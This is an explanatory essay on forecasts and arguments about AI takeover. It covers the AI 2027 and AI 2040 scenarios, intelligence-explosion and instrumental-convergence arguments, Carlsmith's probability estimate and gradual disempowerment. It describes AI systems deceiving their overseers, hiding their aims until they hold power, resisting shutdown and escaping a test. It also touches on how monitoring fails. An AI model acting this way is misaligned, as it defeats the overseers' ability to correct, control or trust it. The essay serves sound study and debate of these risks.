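A scenario exercise works out a story in which each event has to follow causally from the one before. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (April 2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues described the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland led the all-time ranking of a forecasting tournament. According to its introduction, *AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback, among other things.

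The scenario *AI 2027* starts with clumsy AI agents that order takeaway food and check before they pay. According to a footnote, people are reluctant at first to let agents buy things without oversight, but get used to automatic small purchases as the agents become reliable. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to speed up its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has its own aims. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about research that might expose it. Someone leaks this to the press, and a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

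The story has two endings, which divide at that decision.

- In the race ending, the committee accepts a superficial fix and carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The successor gives excellent advice, so officials trust it with more and more, including an arms-control treaty with China that the two countries' AIs negotiate for their own benefit. Once robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.
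- In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, discovers what it has been doing and shuts it down. OpenBrain rebuilds its AIs so that they reason in language people can read, and eventually produces a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Most people become rich, but a handful of people hold more power than any government has ever had.

The charity 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo in July 2026 for *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It sums up the endings of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The first is an AI takeover, in which officials could have refused at nearly every stage until refusing made no difference. The second is closer to the dominance doctrine than to a takeover, because a few people control the AI.

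Early in 2026 the team graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. It roughly estimated that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on a standard set of programming problems by the middle of 2025, but the best score was about 75. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The scenario places the committee's decision 30 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the decision would come after about 46 months, in early 2029. This calculation is crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AIs take over the research.

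Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario, with its 2027 date, as something like their mode, the single most likely course of events, and say their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later. In the July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for fully automating AI research. He has also pointed out that the scenario underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

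The graded part of the story was the easy part, covering benchmark scores and clumsy agents. None of it involved an AI hiding its aims to gain power, so it can't help anyone judge which of the two endings is more likely. The team also graded its own work, as Kurzweil did. A better reason to take the story seriously is an essay that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out their working before they answer), American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. It also overestimated AI-powered persuasion, as he admits. That is an impressive list, but many people made forecasts in 2021, and readers have heard most about the one that did well.

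### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. The announcement describes its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the team recommends that governments carry out the plan, but does predict what would follow if they did.

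In the first step, an American president concludes in 2029 that the United States can't slow down alone without letting China overtake it, and proposes that both countries slow down together. China accepts, partly because it has the same fears and partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He thinks arms-control treaties are a weaker parallel because nuclear weapons are unlikely to turn on their owners.

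Neither government trusts the other, so the deal depends on counting chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors from each country check the other's chips until both governments are confident they have found all but 1 or 2 per cent. In Kokotajlo's version, the rest of the plan has four principles.

1. Buy time by forbidding a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs at an ever faster rate.
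2. Publish nearly all AI research, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models and what values they put in. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. Let many companies and countries catch up, so that no single group commands an overwhelming lead.
4. Keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapsed, both sides would have far more chips than before and could race faster, so new data centres must be easy to destroy. The United States builds some of its own in Mongolia and China builds some in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

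In Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries stop there. By then most Americans have no paid work and live on a dividend from AI. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) says that vast numbers of expert-level AIs next work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from rival companies watch them. These safeguards would be useless against a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to Plan A, but the essay gives only his own opinion.

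Alexander also gives three reasons why the pause can't last for ever. Treaties decay, as the main American-Russian nuclear treaty did when it expired in 2026. A government that had hidden its 1 or 2 per cent of chips could use them to build something decisive after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and methods improve, a dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that no inspector could find it.

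Plan A is one of several plans in the document. The table gives figures that Hamamoto collected from the document's supplements. Lifland estimated the chance that each plan, if attempted from early 2029, would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, and said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of answers from five of the six authors.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
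|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts progress at the frontier indefinitely | No estimate | No separate estimate |

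So the team considers the worst plan in the table the most likely and the plan it recommends improbable. 80,000 Hours gives slightly better odds, of 5 to 20 per cent, for Plan A or something like it, and reports that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under such a plan. Lifland's figure implies a 28 per cent chance of takeover alone. Catastrophe and takeover aren't identical, but the gap between the estimates suggests that even people who know the plan well can't estimate its risks precisely. The team has also called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

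### How authority passes to AI in 2040

By 2040 in the scenario, researchers are confident that the expert-level AIs are aligned. People then give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. An American president or a Chinese leader still makes day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. A mayor could still close a port city to stop a virus, but a general could not use the emergency to seize the capital.

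This is a handover that leads to AI guardianship over a small but decisive set of powers. People set the aims beforehand, when they choose the AIs' values. They can still overrule an AI on ordinary policy, but not on the use of force. The plan keeps its progress reversible for ten years, but its final step is irreversible. Hamamoto reports that institutions and equipment pass to AIs until people could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to.

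Alexander would take this step because he thinks the dangers remaining by then come from people. Misaligned humans might break a treaty, run a secret weapons programme or start a nuclear war, and an aligned AI with the final say would prevent this. The argument works only if the researchers are right about alignment. If the AIs were only pretending to be aligned, the handover would lead to the same outcome as the race ending of *AI 2027*. The plan partly allows for this, since the pause can continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it.

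The most detailed published criticism came from a consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to find faults in the scenario, and the project asked for it to be published at the launch. The consultant's first complaint was that Plan A is really an optimistic forecast, and that readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included for realism. The handover is the most important example. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over power in 2040. The consultant objected that most people could not understand such a decision in that time, let alone consent to it, and that international regulators would be running the process rather than each country's citizens. The doubt about consent matters most for human agency, because a handover without valid consent would also be a takeover. The consultant wanted a far slower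 handover and advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

The consultant also objected to the premise that America and China are racing, arguing that it may encourage them to race when both governments will probably worry more about AI's effect on politics at home. Another objection was that the team expects too sudden a jump in AI's power, given that impressive test scores have so far changed the world much less than people would once have guessed. Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the criticisms in general but not with this last one. He cited his forecasting record and the growth in revenue, and argued that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important kind. On China he has moved partway towards the consultant's view, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

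Other readers objected to the second principle. They argued that if companies must publish their research, one may publish a method so efficient that anyone could build a dangerous AI on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. The team replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that the plan includes measures to slow the discovery of better methods.

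### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

A single detailed story leaves readers to guess what would happen if one of its assumptions failed. To address this, the Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios in *The future of AI* (2025). They differ in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two possible endings.

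| Scenario | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and becomes useful in many narrow jobs |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and gain control of the market |
| Diplomacy | Serious incidents push governments to cooperate |
| Arms Race | America and China compete for a decisive advantage |
| Takeoff | AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence |

CFG arrived at the two variables through a longer procedure. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international agreement exists. These questions have $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 outside experts,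 none of whom came from industry.

CFG decided not to give the scenarios probabilities, and readers can't infer them by counting scenarios because the selection was not random. For example, CFG left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale harm, explaining that these were not unlikely but less useful for planning. A set chosen this way will contain more trouble than a random sample would.

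In one ending, Loss of Control, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032. Several of the others involve a loss of agency even though no AI seeks power. In Silicon Blackmail, five American companies own the tools that European offices depend on. When the European Union enforces its laws against them, the companies begin to suspend their services, and Europe has no adequate replacement. Europe keeps its legal right to refuse but suffers heavily when it uses it. A mayor with no staff left to carry out a different plan has a similar practical problem, but here the pressure comes from company executives.

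Because the scenarios have dates, readers can partly check them. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026 and investors lose interest in giant data centres. That has not happened. AIs have continued to complete longer coding tasks, to the point where, as Kokotajlo notes, the best-known benchmark for task length has saturated. Plateau's timetable was wrong, though the scenario could still prove right in a later year.

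### Intelligence Rising

In the exercises above, a small team decides what every government and company does. In a role-playing exercise, different people make those decisions and have to react to one another. Shahar Avin and other researchers developed one such game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams of players represent governments and leading AI companies. Each turn represents about two years. Players announce policies, negotiate in public or in secret, and divide their resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. A facilitator decides what happens next, using dice for the uncertain parts. The game can end with a very powerful AI, and whether that AI is safe depends partly on how much the players invested in safety.

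A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years. Races between teams were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that turned out to be fragile. Cybersecurity was very important because teams that fell behind could steal technology they had failed to build. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

These findings are useful for understanding how people behave under pressure. A player who arrives determined to be careful may find that much harder once a rival is one turn away from winning. But the findings come from facilitators' recollections, not a controlled experiment, and most players were already interested in AI policy. The designers also wrote the rules that make hurriedly built AI dangerous, so a bad result from racing isn't independent evidence that racing is dangerous.

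### What detail adds, and the error it invites

Detail makes a forecast easier to test. If a scenario has China stealing a model in early 2027, readers can check it by that summer, but no date would disprove "machines will take control." Detail also exposes gaps in a plan. The AI Futures Project argues that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a believable story in which they succeed, and it tested Plan A this way before recommending it.

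Each step added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely but often makes it feel more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario included the break that the first group was asked about. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

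The arithmetic is simple. Let $S_1$ to $S_{10}$ be ten steps in a story. The chance that all of them happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} P(S_i \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{i-1})$$

A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely overall. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only about a 35 per cent chance ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Plan A could fail because of an American president, a Chinese government, a decade of inspections or an unsolved scientific problem, among other things. Five steps at 60 per cent each would give it about an 8 per cent chance of success, which is within the range Plan A gives.

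The ending of a story can be more likely than the story itself, because other stories can lead there. If China never stole a model, the committee in *AI 2027* might feel less hurried, or it might be just as afraid of an American competitor and make the same choice. The 35 per cent is the chance of one route. Estimating the chance of a takeover would mean adding up the chances of every route to one, including those that nobody has written down.

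## Arguments that AI will take power, and the objections

Two general arguments give reasons to expect AI to take power in many different scenarios, whichever company or government is involved. The first argument describes a sudden takeover, in which an AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years or even months, has aims that nobody meant to give it, and takes power because power would help it achieve almost anything. The second describes a gradual takeover, which no AI has to plan. Firms and governments replace people with AI one job at a time, until they have little reason left to care what people want.

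### The intelligence explosion

The case for the sudden route begins with an argument that Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design machines that were even better designers, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

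Whether it happens depends on how fast AI research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose $I$ is the ability of AI systems at AI research, and that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{k}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $k$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress, after allowing for the growing difficulty. Each doubling of $I$ then takes $2^{1-k}$ times as long as the one before. If $k = 1$, ability doubles at regular intervals. If $k = 1.5$, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so if the first took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. No real system could do that, but people who think $k$ is above 1 have good reason to expect very sudden change. If $k = 0.5$, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last, and AI could do all of its own research without causing an explosion.

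The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that research feeds back so strongly. He points out that chips are improving more slowly than they used to, that research yields less for the same effort, and that any route to better AI is eventually limited by resources and the laws of physics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, treat him as one of the few authors who consider the physical side.

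The usual reply is that such limits exist but may be far above human ability. Alexander accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no compelling argument that this will happen at today's level or slightly below human level.

Measurements of progress don't yet settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth was fast but fairly steady, even though AI systems were doing more and more of the programming at AI companies during those two years. Their help may only have made up for problems getting harder, or it may still have been too small to show. A point on the index may also represent a different amount of ability at the top than at the bottom, so a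 steady rise is only weak evidence against an explosion.

### Pinker, Alexander and the word "smarter"

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to an earlier step, the idea that intelligence is the kind of thing that can grow without limit. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

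Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull people to clever people, and then extrapolate to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

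Alexander answered with his own open letter. He mainly argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the argument for danger requires no subtler definition of intelligence. He also gives evidence that intelligence behaves like a single quantity.

- In people, ability at one mental task goes with ability at others, a pattern that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and when they compare primate species.
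- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test, whether the test is about grammar, trivia or software.
- In 2022 Pinker took part in a dispute about models that couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and they did.

He also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof which argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because some people are tall and others are wide. Words like "big" are vague in close cases, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

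Alexander's argument is the stronger one in this part of the exchange. His record on the trophies is good, and a machine with uneven abilities could still be better than people at everything that matters for taking power. But the 80 per cent figure comes from models that companies built in similar ways, mostly at different sizes, so it partly reflects size. It also doesn't show that models that do better on tests are better at, say, keeping a conspiracy secret.

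Pinker's point about experiment is harder to answer by comparing models. An AI much smarter than any biologist would still have to wait for bacteria to grow. Simulation and better-chosen experiments could shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much. The need for experiments is a reason to expect a slower takeover, but not to rule one out.

Neither man has changed his position much. Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and the critic Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, credited him with describing intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins also noticed that the two agree on much, since both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker concedes that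 he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.

### Goals that nobody chose

A very capable AI is dangerous only if it pursues something people don't want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI built with current methods is close to certain to do so. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar was a source of energy, only for people to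 invent sweeteners that contain no energy.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, also supports this premise. It holds roughly that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. If so, making an AI smarter would not by itself make it kinder.

One objection is that language models are a special case, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing and people can give them goals in plain English. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) mentions an argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that such systems are easier to align than earlier designs, but he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. Defenders of the premise answer that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand what his victim wants.

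Another objection is that talk of goals makes sense only for a being with a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether a chess program "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what such a system will do. Nobody needs a theory of consciousness to predict that the program will take an undefended queen, but the program has never tried to stop anyone from closing its window, even though closing it would lose the game. An AI can therefore pursue a goal within a task without pursuing it anywhere else, and the argument for takeover depends on its pursuing the goal everywhere. That distinction is weaker than it used to be, because companies are building agents that work across many programs for hours at a time.

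### Why almost any goal might lead to power

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Money, computing power and information would also help with nearly any task. So would preventing anyone from changing the goal, since an AI with a new goal would stop working on the old one. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, and most of them are forms of power.

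This argument is the standard answer to Pinker's remark about people who imagine that a tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had missed the argument, which involves no such lust. Singal also explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that, on this view, a machine could kill everyone without malice.

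A small example shows how much can follow from knowing nothing about an AI's goals. Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. If it goes through the left door, it can still bring about outcome A or outcome B, whichever it prefers. If it goes through the right door, it can bring about only C. To someone who knows nothing about its goals, A, B and C are equally likely to be its favourite, so it will choose the left door with a probability of two thirds. In general, if the left door leads to $m$ outcomes and the right door to $n$ different ones,

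$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

If going left leaves 99 outcomes available and going right leaves one, the AI will almost certainly go left. It does this to keep its options open, not because it values power itself.

If there are two outcomes behind each door, however, the probability is one half, and the example gives no basis for a prediction. Tarsney proves a more general result. He represents an AI's choices as a branching tree, assigns its goals at random, and shows that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every set of options. In many situations, therefore, nobody can say which choice is the power-seeking one without knowing the AI's goals. The predictions improve when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because the AI can then still bring about almost any outcome.

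Tarsney concludes that the claim contains some truth but may not predict much. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Thorstad are more critical, and find that the existing arguments and theorems don't support the kind of power-seeking that would be catastrophic. For example, several of the theorems assume that the AI maximises a running total of rewards, a substantial assumption about its goals. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that nobody has defined the idea clearly enough for it to make real predictions, though Arepo admits to not being an expert.

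The assumption of random goals may matter more than any of this. Companies don't choose their AIs' goals at random. If training reliably gave AIs a dislike of seizing power, the two-door calculation would no longer apply to them, just as it doesn't predict that most people will try to become dictators. Instrumental goals are therefore dangerous only if the premise about unwanted goals is also true.

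### From seeking power to getting it

An AI might also want power and fail to get it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that both sides of the debate pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI gets power only if people connect it to things it can act on, and they do that slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. A system has to work well in less important jobs before a hospital or an army relies on it. An AI that followed instructions so literally that it would turn the world into paperclips would first fail at simple tasks, such as ordering office stationery, and people would not trust it with more important ones.

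Narayanan and Kapoor also think alignment is only one of many safeguards. Engineers already limit what a program can access, monitor what it does and build in ways to stop it. Nearly all software has aims that nobody has verified, and these methods still work on it.

The stationery example doesn't cover an AI that understands when it is being tested and behaves well until it has more power, which is how the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* wins officials' trust. Monitoring also works only if somebody does it. In July 2026, as Singal recounts, OpenAI learned from an outside company, Hugging Face, that a swarm of its own agents had broken out of a test. Both sides can cite this failure of ordinary safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations look sensible after the incident, but their expectation that companies will follow them looks less justified.

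Other AIs might also defend people. According to Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, the same systems that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it, and AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. This is a reasonable reply to fears about human attackers, but it is less reassuring if the AIs in charge of the defence have the wrong goals.

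### Carlsmith's multiplication

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to combine all these doubts in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other five stayed the same.

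| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can afford to build AIs that plan, understand their strategic position and outdo the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to use them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive anyway | 40% | 12.8% |
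| Damage: some of the AIs in use seek power and do enormous harm | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: this loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six gives the total:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The total changes in proportion to each factor, so someone who put alignment difficulty at 4 per cent instead of 40 would get about 0.5 per cent. If each of the first five factors were ten percentage points lower, the total would fall to 1.8 per cent, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to 12. Progress since 2021 has mostly affected the premise about possibility. Raising that from 65 to 95 per cent increases the total only to about 7.5, because most of the doubt was about alignment and whether people could stop an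 AI that went wrong.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. He didn't give new figures for the six premises in his note about the change, but small increases could explain it, since multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15 would double the total.

Pinker has little patience with this kind of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who worry about AI build long chains out of "one dubious assumption after another". In the exchange with Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, he called such probabilities "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. The first complaint is less damaging to Carlsmith than to most, because multiplication is exactly the way to account for dubious assumptions. If six steps are all doubtful, the total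 should be small, and 5 per cent is a fairly small number. (For the end of human self-government, it is also an alarming one.)

The second complaint is stronger. Open Philanthropy paid reviewers to comment on the report, and although they had all read the same arguments, the totals they reached with their own probabilities ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Two people can use the calculation to find out where they disagree, but not to decide which of them is right.

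Yudkowsky worries about an error in the other direction, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. When estimating a later step, people also find it hard to assume that the earlier ones have really happened. In a world that had already suffered enormous damage from AIs seeking power, the chance that they would go on to win might be well above 40 per cent. The total also covers only one route to disaster.

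### The review of 81 papers

Because experts in the same field disagree so widely, the quality of the published arguments matters. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals and narrowed 233 results to 81 papers mainly about AI and existential risk. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

The reviewers found that many of the papers assume AI will become conscious or self-aware, without offering evidence. The papers seldom define artificial general intelligence clearly. Many calculate dates and probabilities, which in the reviewers' opinion makes them seem more precise than the evidence justifies. Hardly any discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

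The complaint about missing economics and politics is fair, and it applies to the equation for the intelligence explosion, which leaves out factories. The complaint about consciousness is a good one against the papers concerned, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, which don't mention consciousness. Bareis and colleagues don't report how many of the 81 papers make each mistake, so "many" is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that journals leave out part of the debate, and their search came before *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the main paper on gradual disempowerment. A weak literature is a reason to have less confidence in its conclusions, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

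Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related argument that critics should dispute the framing of the public debate instead of the numbers, because AI companies benefit from the belief that their products are too powerful for outsiders to understand and that technical progress is a law of nature. This seems right about who benefits. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit, so someone still has to examine the premises.

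### The gradual route

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors, is about the economics and politics that Bareis and colleagues missed. Kulveit and his co-authors first ask why states and companies serve ordinary people, to the extent that they do. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but these institutions also can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs enough cooperation to keep basic services running.

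AI could remove that need in stages. In a typical rich country, income tax and social insurance contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue, so the government quickly has to worry about mass unemployment. If most of the revenue came from a few companies that ran data centres, it would worry about those companies instead. Governments also need soldiers to obey. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An automated army would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to.

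Changes in one institution would speed up changes in the others. Companies that no longer depended on workers could spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suited them. AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people that the new arrangement was normal. A firm or country that kept people in charge on principle would lose business to those that didn't. According to Kulveit and co-authors, none of this requires an AI to deceive anyone or seek power, and it could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

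The most obvious objection is that people could still vote to tax the data centres and share out the money. Norway is an encouraging case, because its government has enormous oil revenue and still answers to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Many other states that depend on oil money treat their citizens much worse. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government has a source of income besides its people, but they can't show what would happen if the government hardly needed its people for anything.

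A second objection is that AI advisers would warn people. If everyone had a capable and loyal assistant, voters might understand their interests better and organise sooner, which could help a great deal. But people often see a collective problem coming and still don't act, because acting alone would put them at a disadvantage. A shopkeeper may know that automated shops are bad for the town and automate anyway, because the shop across the road already has.

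Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a strong objection to the sudden route but a weaker one to the gradual route. If AI spread slowly through the economy over decades, people would have time to adapt and change course, but this slow spread is also how Kulveit and co-authors expect people to lose influence. The two sides disagree about what people will do with the time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to become controlling AI, while Kulveit and co-authors expect competition to make that work look like a needless expense.

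### Intent and accident

The two routes also differ in whether anyone intends harm. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort futures in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone according to who, if anyone, intended the killing, and place each future in the first category that fits.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become the main producers, consumers and voters; solar panels replace farmland and people starve |
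| States | Drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation escalate a border conflict into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a virus and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity gone gets help from AI |
| AI | The race ending of *AI 2027* would belong here |

Only the last of the five categories requires an AI that plans to kill people, so solving that problem alone would leave the other four. The list gives no probabilities, so the last category isn't necessarily a fifth of the danger. The sorting rule also makes that category smaller, because any case in which both a government and an AI intended to kill goes in the government category.

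The three categories with human intent aren't necessarily takeovers. In the story about the robotics company, people still make the decisions, though terrible ones. The first category is the gradual route with a much worse ending. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, AI politicians start as advisers to humans who promise to rubber-stamp their advice, and robots later gain legal rights and outnumber human voters. When hungry people revolt, machines kill them "as pests", so the label "unintentional" is not quite accurate. The taxonomy covers only killing, so it leaves out futures in which people lose their influence but live comfortably.

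### Who decides on each route

If AI takes power suddenly, its aims will be an accidental result of training, and its developers' intentions will stop mattering once it can act on its own. Before then, a company could decline to build the system or a government could forbid it. Afterwards nobody could overrule it, and the reasoning about instrumental goals implies that nobody could undo the result either, since a capable AI would have acted early to prevent that. People could therefore influence the outcome only in advance, perhaps without knowing how long they had.

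In a gradual takeover, people still officially set the aims, but competition limits which aims they can pursue. Somebody agrees to each step, but nobody agrees to the outcome as a whole. For example, a port city can refuse to replace its epidemiologists with AI, but its taxes will then be higher than those of the city along the coast, and the gap will grow as more of its neighbours make the switch. Reversing the process is easy at first but gets harder, and there may be no particular day on which it becomes impossible.

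People with very little political power have recovered it before, but they usually had something to withhold. Although most Black residents of Montgomery couldn't vote during the bus boycott of 1955–56, they made up about three quarters of the bus passengers, and they stayed off the buses for over a year. It took a court ruling to end segregation on the buses, but the boycott cost the bus company a lot of money in the meantime. People whose work and spending nobody depended on could still go to court, but they couldn't apply that kind of economic pressure while they waited.

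## Arguments for and against letting AI look after humanity

People might also give power to an AI deliberately, because they expect it to govern better than they can. The basic argument for doing so, that the wise should rule, is much older than computers, and the main objections to it are old as well.

### Plato's navigator and Dahl's reply

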